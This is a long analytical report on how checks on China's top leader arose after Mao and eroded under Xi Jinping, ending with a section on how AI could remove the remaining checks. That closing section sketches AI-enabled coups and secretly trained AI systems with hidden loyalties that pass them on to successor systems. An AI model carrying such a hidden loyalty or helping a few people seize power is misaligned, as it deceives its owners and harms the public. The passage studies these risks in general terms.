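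The party had promised collective leadership before 1976. As Miller shows in *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi Jinping as General Secretary*, the party constitution of 1956 already required committees to decide all important issues collectively, in much the same words as the constitution of 1982. The 1956 congress also restored the Politburo Standing Committee. The rule was clear, but nobody could enforce it against Mao, who was forcing his colleagues to confess their errors less than two years later.

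The presidential term limit was much harder to ignore. The constitution allowed a president only two consecutive five-year terms. But the general secretary and the chairman of the party's military commission held the real power, and they had no such limit. So when the legislature abolished the presidential limit in 2018, it removed a signal about the leader's plans more than a barrier to them.

Retirement rules were similarly weakest at the top. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, explains that written rules set retirement ages for officials at various levels and barred them from serving more than two terms in the same position, but no document set an age limit for Politburo members. In 1997 Jiang set the limit at 70 to get rid of a rival, Qiao Shi, and exempted himself, although he was 71. In 2002 the limit fell to 68, which forced out another popular leader, Li Ruihuan.

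The party never fully separated itself from the government. Deng wanted ministries and factory managers to run their own affairs and objected to leaders holding several posts at once. But from 1993 Jiang was general secretary, military chairman and president, and his successors have also held all three posts.

Ending mass campaigns probably mattered more than many of the formal rules. In 1978 the party dropped the slogan that made class struggle its central task. It then removed the inherited class labels from the vast majority of former landlords and rich peasants. Local officials had used those labels to choose whom to kill in Daoxian and Guangxi. In 1980 the legislature deleted the right to put up "big-character posters" from the constitution. This denied that right to any future Red Guards, and also to the peaceful critics who had recently used it on Beijing's Democracy Wall.

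Household farming changed daily life the most. In the late 1970s some villages began dividing collective land among families, who delivered a quota to the state and kept or sold the rest. The party first tolerated this, then promoted it, and by the end of 1983 almost every village had switched. The government also raised the prices it paid for crops and reopened village markets. Families could now store grain, and if the harvest failed they could buy food and look for other work.

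This constraint did not depend on leaders being willing to follow a rule. A few men in Beijing could quietly drop a retirement custom, but to bring back the communes they would have had to take land and grain from hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether the rules bound anyone

Scholars who think the political reforms were real point above all to succession. Jiang and Hu Jintao each retired and handed power to a successor. Shirk considers these peaceful handovers the main source of what the political scientist Andrew Nathan called China's "authoritarian resilience". Such handovers were rare under communist rule. Shirk writes that no communist ruler before Jiang had left office except through death or a coup, although Vietnam's party leader Nguyen Van Linh retired in 1991.

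Torigian, in *China's leadership power increasingly concentrated*, calls it a myth that Deng was the father of collective leadership. He argues that Deng used his famous speech of August 1980 to attack Hua, who still held the top posts in the party and government. Two men who knew Deng well, Zhao Ziyang and the conservative politician Deng Liqun, said the same. The party stopped distributing the speech that October because strikes in Poland had made talk of political reform seem dangerous.

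Torigian thinks the party lost a real chance of collective leadership when Hua fell. He cites the historians Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun, who found no real difference between Hua and Deng on economic reform and concluded that Deng won by making false charges. An episode in Teiwes and Sun (2023) also suggests that colleagues could disagree under Hua. In June 1979 Hu Yaobang told a session of the legislature that many comrades had criticised him for supporting democracy activists, but that he would keep his own opinion. Eight months later he joined the Politburo Standing Committee.

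However, Hua was somewhat less modest than he appears in this account. Some of the evidence for his modesty comes from his own recollections, and for a time the party's newspaper printed his quotations on its front page, as it had Mao's.

The political scientist Joseph Fewsmith extends the criticism to later leaders in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021). He argues that each general secretary still had to win power by placing his own supporters in important posts, and that outsiders mistook a balance between factions for a system of rules.

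Deng's career is the best evidence for the sceptics. China Brief's *Putting Xi’s Imperial Presidency in Perspective* notes that the only top position he ever held was chairman of the military commission. He left the Standing Committee in 1987, but the Central Committee secretly agreed that autumn to keep referring the most important questions to him. Around that time Chen Yun, another party elder, asked Zhao Ziyang why the Standing Committee never met. Zhao replied that he was "just a big secretary" and that the committee could meet once Chen had talked to Deng. According to Torigian, Deng often avoided meetings so that Chen would have no occasion to argue with him. In 1992, when he held no high office, Deng threatened to remove Jiang.

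Deng's treatment of Hu Yaobang is even harder to reconcile with the rules. In January 1987 Deng and other elders, who thought Hu had been too soft on student protests, had him criticised for several days at a special meeting. An enlarged Politburo session attended by retired leaders then accepted his resignation without waiting for the Central Committee. This offended many party leaders, including Xi Jinping's father.

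Yet the party tightened its rules afterwards. It required the Standing Committee to report regularly to the Politburo, which began to meet about once a month. Jiang later refused to take office through a process like the one that had removed Hu. These leaders evidently cared about procedure, even if they could not impose it on Deng.

Torigian is persuasive about Deng's motives, but a rule can outlast the motives behind it. The age limit of 68 began as a way to remove a rival, and by 2012 leaders accepted it as normal. Customs like this restrained leaders somewhat under Jiang and Hu Jintao, when no leader dominated his colleagues, but they did little to restrain Deng, whose greater power made limits more necessary.

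Even the 2002 handover owed much to Deng, who had picked Hu Jintao as Jiang's eventual successor ten years earlier. Xi was the first leader whose selection did not depend on Deng. He is widely believed to have beaten Li Keqiang in a 2007 advisory vote of the Central Committee, though a small group of current and retired leaders made the final choice.

Deng's rule was still much safer for his colleagues than Mao's had been. Hua kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002, and Hu Yaobang stayed on the Politburo until he died, whereas Liu Shaoqi had died in custody under Mao. Ministers who fear for their lives will speak up less often than those who expect only to lose their jobs for disagreeing.

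The government also became quicker to correct some mistakes. In August 1988, at Deng's urging, the Politburo approved a plan to free most prices. Shoppers emptied the stores and savers queued to withdraw their money, and the government shelved the plan within weeks. The leaders could see the queues for themselves, so nobody had to risk writing to Deng to criticize the plan. Through markets, they now had a source of bad news that local officials could not falsify.

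It is much less certain that the political rules prevented a catastrophe. None of Mao's immediate successors wanted another Great Leap, so the rules never had to stop one. There is a stronger case that household farming prevented a catastrophe, because it removed a specific cause of the famine whatever the leader wanted.

### June 1989

Students began to gather in Tiananmen Square after Hu Yaobang died on 15 April 1989. By mid-May they were on hunger strike, and huge crowds were marching through Beijing in support. Zhao Ziyang, now general secretary, wanted to calm the protesters through dialogue. On 17 May the Standing Committee met at Deng's home, and Deng decided to impose martial law.

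In his secretly recorded memoir, published after his death as *Prisoner of the State* (2009), Zhao says that two of the committee's five members supported martial law, two opposed it and one stayed neutral. There was no formal vote. Torigian writes that a majority of the committee personally opposed using force, as did the military leadership and many of the party's elders. By both accounts, Deng went ahead without the support of a majority of the committee.

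Crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city. On the night of 3 June the army returned with tanks and live ammunition and shot its way to the square. Most of the victims died on the roads leading there. The government acknowledged about 300 deaths, including soldiers, and other estimates range from several hundred to a few thousand. The Central Committee formally dismissed Zhao about three weeks later, and he spent more than fifteen years under house arrest, until his death.

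The killings took far fewer than a million lives, but they are a good test of whether Deng's colleagues could stop him. The head of the party openly opposed him and lost. Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his soldiers into Beijing. His army went in without him, and a military court sent him to prison. Ordinary residents delayed Deng for two weeks by standing in the road, which was longer than the Standing Committee delayed him.

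The violence did not spread as it had in 1968. The police arrested thousands of people and the courts sentenced some workers to death, but officials did not hunt for hidden enemies in every village. In Beijing, party members had to account for what they had done during the protests, and many workplaces quietly protected their staff. The end of class labels and mass campaigns may have helped contain the repression. Deng also wanted to continue economic reform and did not want another Cultural Revolution.

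June 1989 is therefore weak evidence about collective leadership, because there was no collective leadership on the decision that mattered. The one-child policy is better evidence.

### The one-child policy

On 25 September 1980, five weeks after Deng's speech about concentrated power, the Central Committee published an open letter asking party members to have only one child. Local governments soon enforced the limit on ordinary couples. Deng, Chen Yun and Hua Guofeng disagreed about other things, but all of them supported strict birth control, and no dictator had forced it on reluctant colleagues. The party complained about the "excessive rate of growth in our population" in the same resolution that condemned Mao's arbitrary rule.

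There was evidence against such a drastic policy at the time, since births per woman had already fallen from almost six in 1970 to below three in 1979. *Just One Child* (2008), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces the decision largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who applied the mathematics of control systems to population. He projected that China could have more than four billion people within a century if women went on having three children each. The leaders found his work impressively scientific, and few people could challenge it because Mao's government had suppressed demography and sociology for two decades.

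The worst year of the one-child policy was 1983, when the government ordered sterilisation for couples who already had two children. Doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Villagers were furious. The leadership replaced the minister in charge and allowed more exceptions in 1984. Most provinces eventually let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Leaders noticed the harm and reduced it within about a year, faster than Mao had retreated from the Great Leap Forward.

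China's leaders kept the one-child policy until the end of 2015. By the early 1990s, births had fallen below the level needed to replace the population, and in 2004 a group of Chinese scholars formally asked the government to relax the limit. But local officials' careers depended on meeting birth targets, and a large bureaucracy was funded partly by the fines. Many parents who wanted a son aborted female foetuses, and some abandoned or neglected baby girls. Nobody has a reliable count of the girls who died as a result of the policy, partly because the preference for sons is much older than the policy.

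In *Population, Policy, and Politics* (2013), the Chinese demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang compared the one-child policy with Mao's disasters. They argued that the policy's damage could last longer, because leaders had corrected the earlier errors relatively quickly, while families would live with the effects of this one for decades.

Sharing power did not help here, because the leaders agreed with one another and the people who suffered had no vote. Regular succession did not help much either, because each new leader inherited a policy that his predecessors had approved and had little to gain from calling it a mistake. Xi Jinping finally ended the policy after gathering more power than Jiang or Hu Jintao had. A strong leader can sometimes abandon an old error more easily than a committee can, which is one reason some people in the party welcomed his rise.

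## How the constraints have weakened since 2012

Xi Jinping became general secretary in November 2012, when many people in the party thought collective leadership had gone too far. Members of Hu Jintao's Standing Committee had run their policy areas almost like private domains, and army officers were buying promotions. Bo Xilai, an ambitious Politburo member, had just fallen from power after his wife murdered a British businessman. Xi had broad support for restoring discipline. Since then he has removed or weakened eight of the nine constraints that followed Mao's death.

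| Constraint | State at the end of 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on inner-party life | Bent | Still in force, but members risk punishment if they criticise central policy |
| Ban on personality cults | Bent | Party members and schoolchildren study "Xi Jinping Thought" |
| Two-term limit on the presidency | Gone | The legislature abolished it in 2018 |
| Retirement ages | Bent | They bind most officials, but not Xi or the people he wants to keep |
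| Collective leadership | Gone in practice | The wording survives, but no colleague has Xi's standing |
| Division of party from government | Gone | Party bodies have taken over much of the government's work |
| Planned succession | Gone | Xi has no successor in view |
| End of mass campaigns | Bent | No crowds attack officials, but the state mobilised on a huge scale in Xinjiang |
| Household farming and markets | Standing | Farmers keep their plots; large firms face more political pressure |

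### Rules, cults and term limits

The 1980 rules on inner-party life still apply on paper, and in 2016 the Central Committee added a set that also demands collective decisions and forbids flattery of leaders. But in 2015 the party had made "improper discussion" of central policy a disciplinary offence. In 2020 Ren Zhiqiang, a retired property executive and party member, wrote an essay that compared Xi to a naked clown over his handling of Covid. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, officially for corruption.

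In 2017 the party wrote "Xi Jinping Thought" into its constitution, making Xi the first leader since Mao to be named there while in power. Xinhua reported that in October 2026 the Central Committee announced a new branch of the doctrine, "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building". Still, China has nothing like the frenzy of 1966, when crowds waved copies of Mao's quotations at rallies.

Xi has also protected Mao's reputation. In January 2013 he told officials not to use the successes of the reform era to reject the decades before it. In 2016 the authorities took over *Yanhuang Chunqiu*, a history magazine that had published frank articles about the Mao years. Yang Jisheng, who wrote *Tombstone*, had been an editor there.

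The party's third historical resolution, adopted in November 2021, was softer on Mao than the second, from 1981. It did not reverse the earlier verdict, and still listed the Great Leap Forward among the party's mistakes and the Cultural Revolution as the cause of the worst losses since 1949. But it covered both disasters in about a paragraph and devoted roughly half of a long document to Xi's nine years in power. It also left out most of the earlier explanation of how one man had gained so much power, with only the statement that the Central Committee had failed to correct Mao's errors in time, so party members who study the new text may not learn why nobody could stop him.

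On 11 March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. The limit had never applied to Xi's more powerful offices, but discussing term limits became risky. In August 2019, on Deng's birthday, two social media accounts run by the party's newspaper group posted a book chapter about how Deng had ended lifelong tenure for leaders. Censors deleted the chapter, according to the China Media Project, although a party publisher had printed the book in 2013.

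Xi took a third term as general secretary at the October 2022 party congress, when he was 69, a year over the customary limit for Politburo members. He kept Zhang Youxia, a 72-year-old general, on the Politburo, while Premier Li Keqiang and another senior leader, Wang Yang, retired at 67. Ordinary officials still had to retire on schedule. That month, the political scientist Minxin Pei wrote in Project Syndicate that Deng's system of rules was hollow because Deng's self-interest had always outweighed his belief in it.

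### Xi's colleagues

The other six members of the 2022 Standing Committee were all men whom Xi had promoted or who had proved their loyalty to him. Since 2017 each Politburo member has also had to send him a written report on their work every year, which a leader who was only first among equals would not normally require.

The party still endorses shared decision-making in principle. In the Chinese text of the October 2026 communique, the Central Committee called for more inner-party democracy and tighter rules on how the heads of party committees use their power, but it also insisted on the "centralised and unified leadership" of the party centre. Xi evidently wants provincial secretaries to consult their committees, but none of this gives his own colleagues a way to outvote him.

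Few of those colleagues are safe. The purge of the army's leadership began in 2023 with the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, and spread to the defence ministry. Two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, have received suspended death sentences for graft. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of senior officers who have been or may have been purged since 2022. By February 2026 it held 101 generals and lieutenant generals, out of 176 officers in all. According to The Cipher Brief, 36 of them had definitely lost their posts and the other 65 were missing or potentially purged.

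The most important of them was Zhang Youxia, the army's top general and one of its few leaders with combat experience. His father had fought alongside Xi's in the civil war, and observers regarded him as Xi's closest military ally. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The party expelled both in September. The charges included corruption, forming factions and being "disloyal and dishonest to the party", according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

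Fravel writes in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* that the Central Military Commission "has been organizationally decapitated". Of the six generals Xi appointed to it in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin is left, and he is a political officer whose career has been in discipline and personnel.

The party has also targeted civilian leaders. On 24 November 2026 it announced an investigation into Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, whom observers had considered a candidate for the next Standing Committee. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, notes that he is the fourth member of this Politburo to fall. The others are Zhang Youxia, General He Weidong and Ma Xingrui, a former party secretary of Xinjiang. Together they make up one in six of the 24 members elected in 2022.

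Outsiders cannot tell how much of this is about corruption. Some of it surely is, since officers did buy promotions. The Spanish sinologist Xulio Ríos, in Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), thinks the campaign is more than a way to get rid of rivals, though he accepts that it may also break up networks of power. But the motive matters less than the result for premise 4, the claim that a leader can remove the constraints. Xi removed the two highest-ranking generals in the country, and no colleague is known to have delayed it.

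The purges also weaken senior military leaders as a check on political leaders, the one check that worked against the Gang of Four. Marshal Ye Jianying helped Hua Guofeng arrest the Gang, and Zhang Youxia was perhaps Ye's closest equivalent in today's army.

The same events could also suggest that Xi is insecure. He chose nearly all of these men himself, so he has either misjudged them badly or found that he cannot rely on anyone for long. Threatening everyone also gives everyone a reason to conspire, as Lin Biao apparently did in 1971. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Infobae, warn that Xi can replace the men but not the trust, and may become more isolated. Even so, an isolated leader whom nobody dares to contradict is no safer for the country than a secure one, and he may know less about what is going on.

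### Party and government

Deng had wanted the party to leave daily administration to the government. In 2017 Wang Qishan, who then ran the party's anti-corruption campaign, told legislators that there was no separation between party and government, only a division of labour under the party's leadership. The next year, party departments absorbed the state offices that managed the civil service, the press, film and religion. The new National Supervisory Commission, which can investigate anyone on the public payroll, shares its staff with the party's discipline inspectors. In 2023 the party created central commissions for finance and for science and technology, which took over more of the cabinet's work.

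Open party control may be more efficient than a pretence of separation between party and government, since the party always had final authority. But a premier with his own area of responsibility could at least bring the leader a different view of the economy. Li Keqiang did this as premier in 2020, when he told reporters that 600 million Chinese people had incomes of about 1,000 yuan a month. The figure was awkward for Xi Jinping, who was about to declare victory over poverty. In 2024 the government cancelled the premier's annual press conference, where Li had given the figure.

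### The Fifth Plenum and the missing successor

The Central Committee's meeting of 26 to 29 October 2026 was about party discipline. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the members named in 2022 were absent, many of them believed to be under investigation. The committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior party members, about half of them from the army, after the Politburo had already decided on all 33. Those expelled included Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for Xi since Xi was a provincial leader. The committee also promoted Zhang Shengmin, the surviving general, to the Politburo.

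In the communique, the Central Committee claimed that the party had found two ways to escape the cycle in which dynasties rise and fall. Mao's was to let the people supervise the government, and Xi's is "self-reform", meaning that the party disciplines itself. Since 2012 the party's inspectors have punished 7.9 million people, including more than 960 senior officials. This may well reduce theft and bribery, but it cannot restrain Xi, because the inspectors work for him.

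Preparations for the 2027 congress began within days. Lee Sang-mok (2026) reports in South Korea's *Electronic Times* that 38 electoral units will choose 2,360 delegates by the end of June. The party will exclude anyone it considers politically unfit, even if they do well in the rest of the assessment.

Nobody has emerged to take over from Xi. He joined the Standing Committee in 2007, five years before he became leader, so a successor on the same timetable would have to appear in 2027 to be ready by 2032. Few observers expect that to happen. Ríos mentions Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice-premier, as someone to watch, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi is preparing him for the job.

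Neil Thomas and two colleagues at the Asia Society Policy Institute describe why Xi might wait to name an heir. Naming one would give power to a subordinate whose decisions Xi could not fully control or predict, but without an heir, nobody gains the experience and authority to replace him. Mao faced the same problem and ruined two heirs. If Xi died suddenly, his colleagues would have to settle the succession among themselves, with a depleted high command and no recent precedent.

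### Campaigns and markets

Xi has not revived Mao-style mass campaigns. He uses inspectors to investigate officials rather than encouraging students to attack them. But he praises the "Fengqiao experience", a method from 1963 in which local people helped the party to watch and reform supposed class enemies. The modern version mostly involves settling disputes and reporting trouble in the neighbourhood. The state can still mobilise huge numbers of people quickly, as it did during the pandemic and in Xinjiang, but officials direct them.

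Markets have survived best. Farming families still manage their own plots, and in 2017 Xi promised to extend their contracts by another thirty years. About two-thirds of Chinese people now live in cities and buy their food. Large private firms have faced more interference. In 2020 regulators blocked the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them, and in 2021 the government suddenly destroyed most of the private tutoring industry. But after growth slowed, Xi became more conciliatory towards them. He met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in February 2025, and a law to protect private business took effect that May.

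This constraint is sturdy because hundreds of millions of people would notice at once if it disappeared. But it protects them only while the state lets them use it, as people in Shanghai learned during the 2022 lockdown.

### Zero-Covid

When the pandemic began, officials suppressed bad news, as officials had under Mao. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. On 23 January the government sealed off the city. It then tried to eliminate every outbreak in China through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, a policy called zero-Covid.

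Xi's policy worked very well for two years. Life was close to normal in most of China while hospitals abroad were overwhelmed, and the official death toll at the end of 2021 was below 5,000. At that point, a 2020 prediction that the policy would end in disaster would have seemed wrong.

The Omicron variant, which spread far more easily, changed the balance between the policy's benefits and harms in early 2022. The 25 million residents of Shanghai, China's richest city, spent about two months under lockdown that spring. Many ran short of food because they could not go out to buy it and deliveries broke down. Some people died after hospitals turned them away. In September, a bus taking people to quarantine crashed in the middle of the night in Guizhou province, killing 27. China's economy grew by 3% that year, against a target of about 5.5%.

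By May there was evidence that the policy could not last. That month Cai and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, published *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China*. They estimated that an uncontrolled Omicron wave would kill about 1.55 million people, because too many old people were unvaccinated. They also found that vaccinating those people and supplying antiviral drugs could prevent most of the deaths. The government could therefore have used the remaining months of lockdown to prepare for reopening.

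The Politburo Standing Committee met on 5 May 2022 and ordered officials to fight anyone who distorted, doubted or rejected the zero-Covid policy. When the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable a few days later, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. The government spent heavily on testing but never approved the foreign mRNA vaccines for general use, and in late November only 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. Li Qiang, who had run Shanghai during its lockdown, had just become the second-ranking official in the party.

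On 24 November a fire in an apartment block killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where many residents had been under lockdown for more than three months. People across China believed that the restrictions had trapped the victims or delayed the fire engines, which officials denied. Over the next few days, crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai shouted for Xi to step down. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions.

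The protests probably sped up a retreat from the policy that had already begun, and may have made it disorderly. The government had relaxed some rules on 11 November, before the protests. Local governments were also running out of money, and the virus was spreading too widely for officials to contain. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether any of Xi's colleagues pressed him to change course.

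Hospitals had little time to prepare, and the wave came in the middle of winter. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, a figure that excluded deaths at home.

| Estimate | Period | Deaths (millions) | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (2023) | December 2022 to February 2023 | 1.41 | 1.14 to 1.73 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2023) | December 2022 and January 2023 | 1.87 | 0.71 to 4.43 |

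Du and colleagues modelled the epidemic. Xiao and colleagues used obituaries from three universities, then extrapolated to the whole country using data on internet searches about funerals. University staff are not typical of China's population, and the range is very wide because there was so little data.

These figures are above this report's threshold for a catastrophe, but a virus caused the deaths, and every country that reopened lost people. By the middle estimates, China lost roughly 1.0 to 1.3 people per thousand in the exit wave, while the United States had recorded more than 3 Covid deaths per thousand by then. Zero-Covid probably saved a great many lives overall. The man-made part of the toll is the number of people who would have lived if the government had prepared its exit. If better preparation could have saved half of those who died in the exit wave, the man-made toll would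 be some 700,000 to 900,000 people, just short of the threshold. That is a large toll for a mistake about timing, though the estimate is only a rough guess.

So zero-Covid doesn't fully support either side. Xi kept a failing policy for months after the evidence had turned against it, punished people who doubted it, and promoted the man who had carried out its worst episode. Mao had behaved the same way in 1959. But Xi abandoned zero-Covid about nine months after the Shanghai outbreak began, whereas Mao took two years to retreat from the Great Leap Forward after learning that it was causing deaths. Xi also ended his policy completely and did not relaunch it once the pressure had eased.

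Xi could still be corrected on zero-COVID, but the pressure seems to have come more from events and protests than from his colleagues. That kind of correction depends on the harm being visible in large cities and the policy being too expensive to continue. It also came too late to be orderly. Afterwards the police quietly tracked down and detained some of the protesters, and in February 2023 the Standing Committee called the outcome a miracle in human history. Xi's position barely suffered. ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023), by Neil Thomas, attributes this to the political base he had secured at the party congress a few weeks before the protests.

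### Xinjiang

Unlike people in Shanghai, the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who numbered about 11.6 million in the 2020 census, could not make the government notice their suffering. Deadly ethnic riots broke out in 2009 in Xinjiang, their home region in China's far west, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens of people in several attacks in 2013 and 2014. Xi responded by calling for a struggle against terrorism and separatism with "absolutely no mercy".

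From 2017 the authorities held Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in camps without trial. They held around a million people by most estimates, and some estimates are higher. Police records from one Uyghur county leaked in 2022, and the researcher Adrian Zenz calculated that more than 12% of adults there had been in a camp or a prison in 2017 and 2018. Common reasons for detention included praying, growing a beard and having relatives abroad. Police software picked out many of the suspects.

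The government described the camps as vocational schools and said that everyone had graduated by the end of 2019. But Xinjiang's prosecutors reported charging more than 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021, and officials moved many detainees to prisons. Officials also enforced birth limits harshly, and the region's official birth rate fell by almost half, from 15.9 per thousand in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The American government calls the campaign genocide.

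The New York Times report *'Absolutely No Mercy'* (Ramzy and Buckley, 2019) uses leaked party documents to describe the case of Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in southern Xinjiang. Wang built large camps as instructed, but he worried that mass detention would anger people and hurt the economy, and he quietly released more than 7,000 detainees. The party removed him, prosecuted him and circulated his confession as a warning to others. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang over their conduct in the campaign, more than twenty times as many as the year before.

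This closely resembles what happened in 1959, when the party punished officials who eased off and others learned not to. The party had abolished inherited class labels after Mao died, but in Xinjiang its officials again treated whole families as suspect because of who they were. More than a million officials and state workers took turns staying in Muslim homes to observe and instruct the residents.

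The repression in Xinjiang is not a catastrophe by this report's definition. Detainees have died in custody, but nobody has a reliable count and there is no evidence of deaths on the scale of a million. The authorities also kept much tighter control than Mao's did. Neighbours did not massacre one another as they had in Daoxian, and the campaign did not spread to the Han Chinese majority. The repression also does not prove that the loss of collective leadership was decisive in creating the camps. Beijing had treated Xinjiang harshly under Hu Jintao too, and a collective leadership frightened by terrorism might have approved them.

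The mass detentions in Xinjiang are the best evidence that China's leaders can still coerce people on a Mao-like scale. They detained a larger share of a population than any party purge had affected in decades, did so on doctrinal grounds, and punished a local official who tried to moderate the policy. It eased only after about three years, perhaps because of foreign criticism or because the leaders thought it had achieved its purpose.

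### Xi and Mao

Most China specialists who doubt that Xi is another Mao start with his childhood. His father, Xi Zhongxun, was a vice-premier whom Mao purged in 1962 over a novel. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards paraded his father in public, and one of Xi's half-sisters died after being persecuted. At 15, Xi went to live in a poor village in Shaanxi province, where he stayed for seven years. He has good reason to hate disorder, and he has never encouraged ordinary people to attack the party.

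Xi seems to have learned from those years that the party must be strong and united, rather than that leaders need limits. In a speech soon after he took office, he complained that when the Soviet party collapsed, nobody had been "man enough" to resist. Joseph Torigian, a biographer of Xi's father, told NPR that Xi cares deeply about how a communist regime can "maintain its purity and not degrade and collapse". Xi fears that China will produce a Gorbachev, much as Mao feared in 1966 that it would produce a Khrushchev. But Mao responded by attacking the party from outside, while Xi cleans it from within.

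Governing through the party offers limited reassurance, because obedient officials did most of the harm in both of Mao's disasters. A leader who hates chaos is unlikely to start another Cultural Revolution, but hating chaos would not have prevented the famine, and it helped to justify the camps in Xinjiang.

Competent administration is a better defence. Xi's China has economists, engineers and epidemiologists whom Mao would have sent to do farm work, and their work still reaches the government. The purges may be making that work less valuable. Brookings' *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026) describes fear among officials at every level. Chen Jining, the Shanghai leader now under investigation, is an environmental scientist who once headed Tsinghua University.

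Fear affects officials differently now than in 1958, when they invented the miraculous results Mao wanted. Xi's inspectors look for corruption and disobedience, so the safest course is often to do nothing. Thomas expects more inertia and less experimentation as a result. Xi complained in a speech published in October 2026 that officials ignored some of his directives or carried them out wrongly, and the party spent part of the year teaching them not to chase showy results. Thomas and his colleagues warn against confusing Xi's dominance with omnipotence, since he has to control a party of about 100 million people. This foot-dragging is a real check on disastrous orders, which need people to carry them out, but it is a poor way to correct mistakes because officials who avoid attention don't report bad news either.

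Deng, like Xi, overruled his colleagues, so strong collective leadership lasted only from the mid-1990s to 2012. But Deng had to reckon with Chen Yun and other elders who had their own standing from the revolution. Xi has outlived or sidelined everyone with that kind of standing. Judging by the purges, his colleagues have largely lost the power to refuse him. It is harder to tell whether they could still replace him, because a plot would stay secret until it succeeded or failed.

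Much of the case for calm depends on Xi's temperament and memories, and he is 73. His successor will probably be too young to remember the Cultural Revolution well, and will inherit an office with far fewer limits than the one Xi took over in 2012.

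## How AI could remove the checks that remain

Even a leader whom no colleague can outvote depends on soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders, and the state needs its people to work. The men around him can plot, as Hua Guofeng and Ye Jianying plotted against the Gang of Four. Crowds can protest. He will also eventually die. The legislature cannot vote to abolish these limits because they do not come from party rules.

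AI might weaken all five, but it would have to do something different in each case.

| Check | What AI would have to do | How near that is at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People must carry out orders | Replace most soldiers, police and officials, and obey the leader in person | Close for much desk work; not yet possible for most physical work |
| Colleagues can conspire | Detect plots among a few thousand insiders, and guard the leader without human guards | Monitoring is feasible; guarding is not |
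| The public can revolt | Identify organisers early and disperse crowds without soldiers | Police can already identify people; dispersing crowds still takes officers |
| The state needs workers | Produce most of the state's income without them | Not yet possible |
| The leader dies | Extend his life greatly, or enforce his programme after his death | Not yet possible |

AI is improving so quickly that "not yet" may mean a few years.

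### Soldiers, police and officials

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow. Machines might carry out orders that most people would refuse.

In China, however, people have refused to obey less often than this suggests, and refusing has seldom been enough. In 1959 officials went on collecting grain from starving villages. When village officials in Daoxian objected to the killings, or a general refused to march on Beijing in 1989, their superiors found others to carry out the orders. Reluctant officials have more often reduced the harm than prevented it. Wang Yongzhi, who quietly released detainees in Xinjiang, did more good than these objectors.

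AI could weaken this check long before it replaced everyone. Suppose an operation needs 20 commanders and fails if any of them refuses, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The operation then has a 12% chance of going ahead. If machines cut the number of commanders to three, the chance rises to 73%. Real armies are less fragile, because a leader can replace a general who refuses, but three loyal commanders would still be easier to find than 20.

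Desk work is the easiest part to automate. AI agents can already do many office tasks that would take a skilled person a day. A government could use these agents to censor posts, audit county accounts and check whether officials had followed instructions. Fewer clerks would then be able to obstruct an order by deliberately losing a file.

Force is harder to automate than surveillance. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a ruler who can watch citizens still needs henchmen to enforce his orders, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. Amodei imagines millions or even billions of armed drones that could follow every citizen around. The war in Ukraine has made drones a central weapon, but he notes that they are not yet fully autonomous.

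Killing people is also easier to automate than governing them. A drone can fire into a crowd, but no robot can yet search a village for hidden grain, or take a family from their flat to a camp and keep them there for a year. A leader may therefore be able to clear a square without soldiers long before being able to remake the countryside without them.

### Taking power with a few people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that seizing power has always required many helpers, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. If AI can do the helpers' work, a handful of people, or even one person, may be enough.

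A head of government could remove these checks openly by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command. Those systems could then carry out orders that the people they replaced would have refused. Someone who builds AI could instead act secretly, by training a system to serve him while it appears to serve its official owner. If that AI then does most of the work of designing the next systems, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. A small group might also get much more capable AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan, break into computers or design weapons before others could respond.

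In a democracy, a leader would usually have to break the law to seize power using AI. China's leader already commands the army, the police and the party, so replacing their staff with obedient machines would look like modernisation. But secret methods of controlling those machines threaten him too, because a rival or an engineer could use them against him.

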